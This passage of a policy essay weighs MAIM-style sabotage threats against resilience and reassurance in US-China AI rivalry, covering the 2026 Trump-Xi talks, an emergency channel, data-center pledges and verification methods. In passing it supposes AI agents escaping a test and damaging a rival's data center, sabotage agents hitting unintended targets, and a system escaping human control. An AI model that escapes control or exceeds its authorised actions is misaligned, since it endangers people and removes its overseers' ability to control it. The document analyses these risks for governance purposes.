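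Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with years between a discovery and its effects on factories or armies. No single moment would then let one country dominate the others, so no government would need to strike before it. He believes that most officials in both countries now see the competition this way, though he accepts that a sudden threshold could change their minds. If AI research began to compound within months, his strategy would be harder to sustain when it was most needed.

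Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept inspections and restraint only if refusing would be worse for them. One case partly supports this. In September 2015, weeks after reports that Washington was preparing sanctions, Xi Jinping promised President Obama that China would not hack companies to steal their commercial secrets. Security companies saw fewer such intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise followed an economic threat and did not require a threat to sabotage Chinese laboratories.

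The United States voluntarily gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly ran an enormous program. The treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered it. This history supports inspection more than it supports threats of sabotage.

The strategies also have different goals. MAIM is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, whereas Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want to prevent a war while countries continue to develop AI. Resilience can protect a country against sabotage, hacking and some accidents, but it is a poor defense if a rival loses control of a system capable of killing everyone, a danger that is half of MAIM's justification. Someone who considers that danger likely has good reason to find both RAND proposals inadequate, but would still need to show that threats of sabotage reduce the danger.

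### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI, which the United States and China had not held since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it and agreed to set up a special channel for major AI emergencies, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported.

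On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions by itself and that humans should always take part in the decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work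 or be monitored.

Neither country appears to have publicly committed to leaving the other's AI projects or data centers alone. The Shenzhen understanding might require a person to approve sabotage by AI agents if the governments considered it a major military action, but an intelligence agency could argue that its operations were not military. Having a person approve the start of an operation also would not necessarily stop the agents from attacking something else.

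The emergency channel could be more useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and damaged a Chinese data center, Washington could tell Beijing before Beijing retaliated. An early warning would be fairly believable, because a saboteur trying to make the damage look like a software bug would be unlikely to announce it. A denial after Beijing complained would be much less believable, because a guilty government would deny it too.

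The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI data centers, as India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, through several military crises. The United States and China could exchange similar lists of data centers, which would reveal little because satellite images already show the largest ones. The promise would have to cover hacking explicitly, and a breach might look like an ordinary fault.

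The political signals are mixed. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", a reassurance tied to the two leaders personally (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The day after the summit he announced "joint guardrails" on AI but added that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In Shenzhen he had rejected any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine, while China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The next round of talks was set for November 27, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

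### Checking an agreement to limit AI projects

An agreement to limit AI projects would need much more verification than a hotline does. In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI can be nearly identical, so inspectors would have to look closely at the inspected country's military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because a bomb program needs distinctive facilities.

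| What inspectors would need to know | Possible method | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centers are | Satellite images and power use | Available, but small or hidden sites could escape notice |
| Where exported chips are | Location checks | Available, with known ways around them |
| Whether a site has shut down | Unplugging it and checking power use and heat | Simple, but the owner must cooperate |
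| Whether chips are serving customers or doing AI research | Hardware that reports on its work, in a data center built for inspection | Still needs prototypes and testing |
| Whether several governments approve a training run | Chips that need joint permission to run | Speculative, with no prototype |

No one has solved the problem of telling whether a data center is being used for research or customer service. This matters most for MAIM's preferred threshold, AI systems that design their successors, but it also matters for milder proposals to pace automated AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests identifying the research activities that pose severe risks and, if a company crosses a set threshold, encouraging it to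 move its chips and staff to safety research or customer service. Satellite images of the data center would not show the change.

Much work remains on verification. IFP recommends that the US government and industry build prototypes, set up places to test verification hardware, and construct a fully verifiable data center. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing without the other country's help, and officials to use the talks with China to prepare verification measures. Ansari estimates that new chip controls would not be widespread before 2032, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely at first on satellites, site visits and whatever the two governments chose to reveal.

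Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. Marking military systems could reduce the danger that a saboteur hits a navy's software by accident, but it would reveal little about a civilian company that was automating its own research.

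### Combining threats with reassurance

Some precautions serve all of Mueller's approaches fairly well, while others help one at the expense of another. The table's entries are judgments that apply his reasoning to particular measures.

| Measure | Makes an attack fail | Makes an attack costly | Makes an attack unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts and backup copies | Helps | Little effect | Little effect, unless the rival relies on being able to stop the project |
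| Better attribution | Helps a little | Helps | Helps, by reducing false accusations |
| Secret or fortified data centers | Helps | Little effect | Hurts |
| Sharing technology | Hurts, if it improves the rival's hacking | Helps, if the owner can withdraw it | Helps |
| Hidden access to the rival's networks | May give warning of an attack | Helps | Hurts if discovered |
| Promise not to attack first | Little effect | Little effect | Helps, if believed |

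Better attribution is the most clearly useful measure, and Mueller considers it "unequivocally desirable". It would also strengthen a promise not to attack, because a country that could identify saboteurs would have less reason to fear that its rival was cheating.

A promise can support a threat if the two concern different behavior. Washington could pledge never to attack Chinese AI projects first and warn that it would retaliate if China attacked American ones. Beijing would then be safe as long as it refrained from sabotage, however good its models became. Under MAIM, the threat applies to AI development, so a government can't make it credibly while also promising to leave its rival's projects alone. A treaty could reduce this conflict between threat and promise by setting limits and allowing specified penalties, such as a halt to chip sales, for a country that inspectors found had broken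 them. But the governments would need working inspections first, because otherwise each would have to judge the other's compliance from outside.
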